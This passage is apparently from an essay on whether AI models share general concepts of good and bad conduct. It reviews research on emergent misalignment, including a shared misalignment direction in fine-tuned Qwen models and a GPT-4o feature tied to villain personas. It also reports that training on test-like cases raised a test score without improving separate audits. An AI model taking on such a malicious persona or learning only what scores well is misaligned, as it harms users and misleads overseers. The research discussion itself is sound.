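Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether different misaligned models share a direction. They took a direction from one misaligned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and removed it from other versions, including some trained on different kinds of harmful data. Misbehaviour fell sharply in those versions too. But every version started from the same pretrained network, so the direction may have existed before the harmful training began. The result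 shows that different kinds of harmful data can act on one existing concept, but not that independently trained networks would develop the same concept, as the convergence claim requires.

The concept may also be narrower than bad conduct. Researchers at OpenAI found a sparse-autoencoder feature that controlled this kind of misbehaviour in GPT-4o, and it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The model may have learned from human writing how villains speak, then taken on that role. A concept of villainy would help a monitor notice a system that had become openly malicious. It would be less useful as a goal, because a system can avoid everything a villain would do and still misunderstand what the baker wants.

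### How far does good training carry over?

Training can also improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments on older Claude models. A model trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving itself in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from acting in one, so the model had probably learned something more general than a list of correct responses. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

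Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the model's score on it, but did not improve the results of separate audits. We would expect this if the training taught the model what scores well on one kind of test. The comparison suggests that the choice of training examples affects which of two similar concepts a model learns to act on. However, the experiments measured behaviour and did not locate a concept of good conduct inside the model, so they can't show that the successful models had learned the concept people wanted.

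However, Lindsey writes in the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over well. But if Claude has one general concept of good conduct, much of its training evidently fails to make its behaviour depend on that concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't predict which training will succeed, because it is about which concepts a system learns, not which ones it acts on.
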